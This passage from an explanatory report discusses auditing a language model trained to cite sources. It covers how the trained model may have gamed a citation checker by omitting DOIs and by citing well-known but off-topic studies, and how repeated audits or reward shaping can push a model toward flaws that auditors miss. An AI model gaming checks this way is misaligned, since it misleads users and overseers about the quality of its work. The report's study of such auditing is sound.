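Meanwhile, the share of references with a DOI (a permanent identifier that links to the paper) fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal interprets this as more careful citing, because the untrained model often invented DOIs. That is plausible, and leaving out a DOI is better than giving a wrong one. But the program rejected a reference if its DOI led to a different paper, and searched by title and author if there was no DOI, so the same reference could fail with a wrong DOI and pass without one. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out DOIs, which were the easiest detail to check, rather than from citing more real papers. To find out how much, an auditor could delete the DOIs from the untrained model's references and run the program again.

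Reading individual answers revealed a fault that the six checks had not covered. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, but the trained model cited better-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Goyal found this by examining only one question, chosen because its score had fallen most.

The project also reports that the program accepted no fake references in a test of 47. It accepted 35, so at most 12 were fake. Even with 12 fakes and no errors, the 95% upper bound on the rate of accepting fakes is 22%.

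### Using the results

Developers can use audit results to shape the reward, to decide when to stop training, or only to inform the release. The first use has the longest history. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), two early systems that answered questions with quoted evidence, trained reward models on people's comparisons of answers. A few hundred audit labels are too few to train a reward model, though they can help repair a checker. Using the labels in either way starts to move the policy towards whatever the auditors accept, such as claims that cite sources too long to read closely. If the same people audit the policy again, they will tend to miss the flaws that this training has made harder to spot.

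When developers use an audit to decide when to stop training, its labels stay out of the reward, but repeating the audit still makes a pass less reliable. Suppose a version passes if auditors find no gamed answers in a sample of 150. If 2% of its answers are gamed and auditors recognise 70% of those, it has a 12% chance of passing. If a developer audits five equally bad versions, each on a fresh sample, there is a 47% chance that at least one passes. Even if auditors recognised every gamed answer, that chance would be 22%.

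An audit used only to inform the release decision is the most independent, but it finds faults when they are hardest to fix. It therefore makes sense to run two kinds of audit for different purposes. During training, auditors can read small targeted samples and report everything they find to the people who maintain the reward. Before release, different auditors can score a random sample of the chosen version's outputs once, without seeing any checker's verdicts.

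The developer should write down the passing score before anyone reads an answer, as with a final held-out checker. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* sets such a rule for its scorer, which must agree with the annotators on at least 70% of claims and reach a kappa of 0.40. If a failed audit leads to a change in the reward, the next audit needs new questions and, if possible, auditors who don't know why the first one failed.
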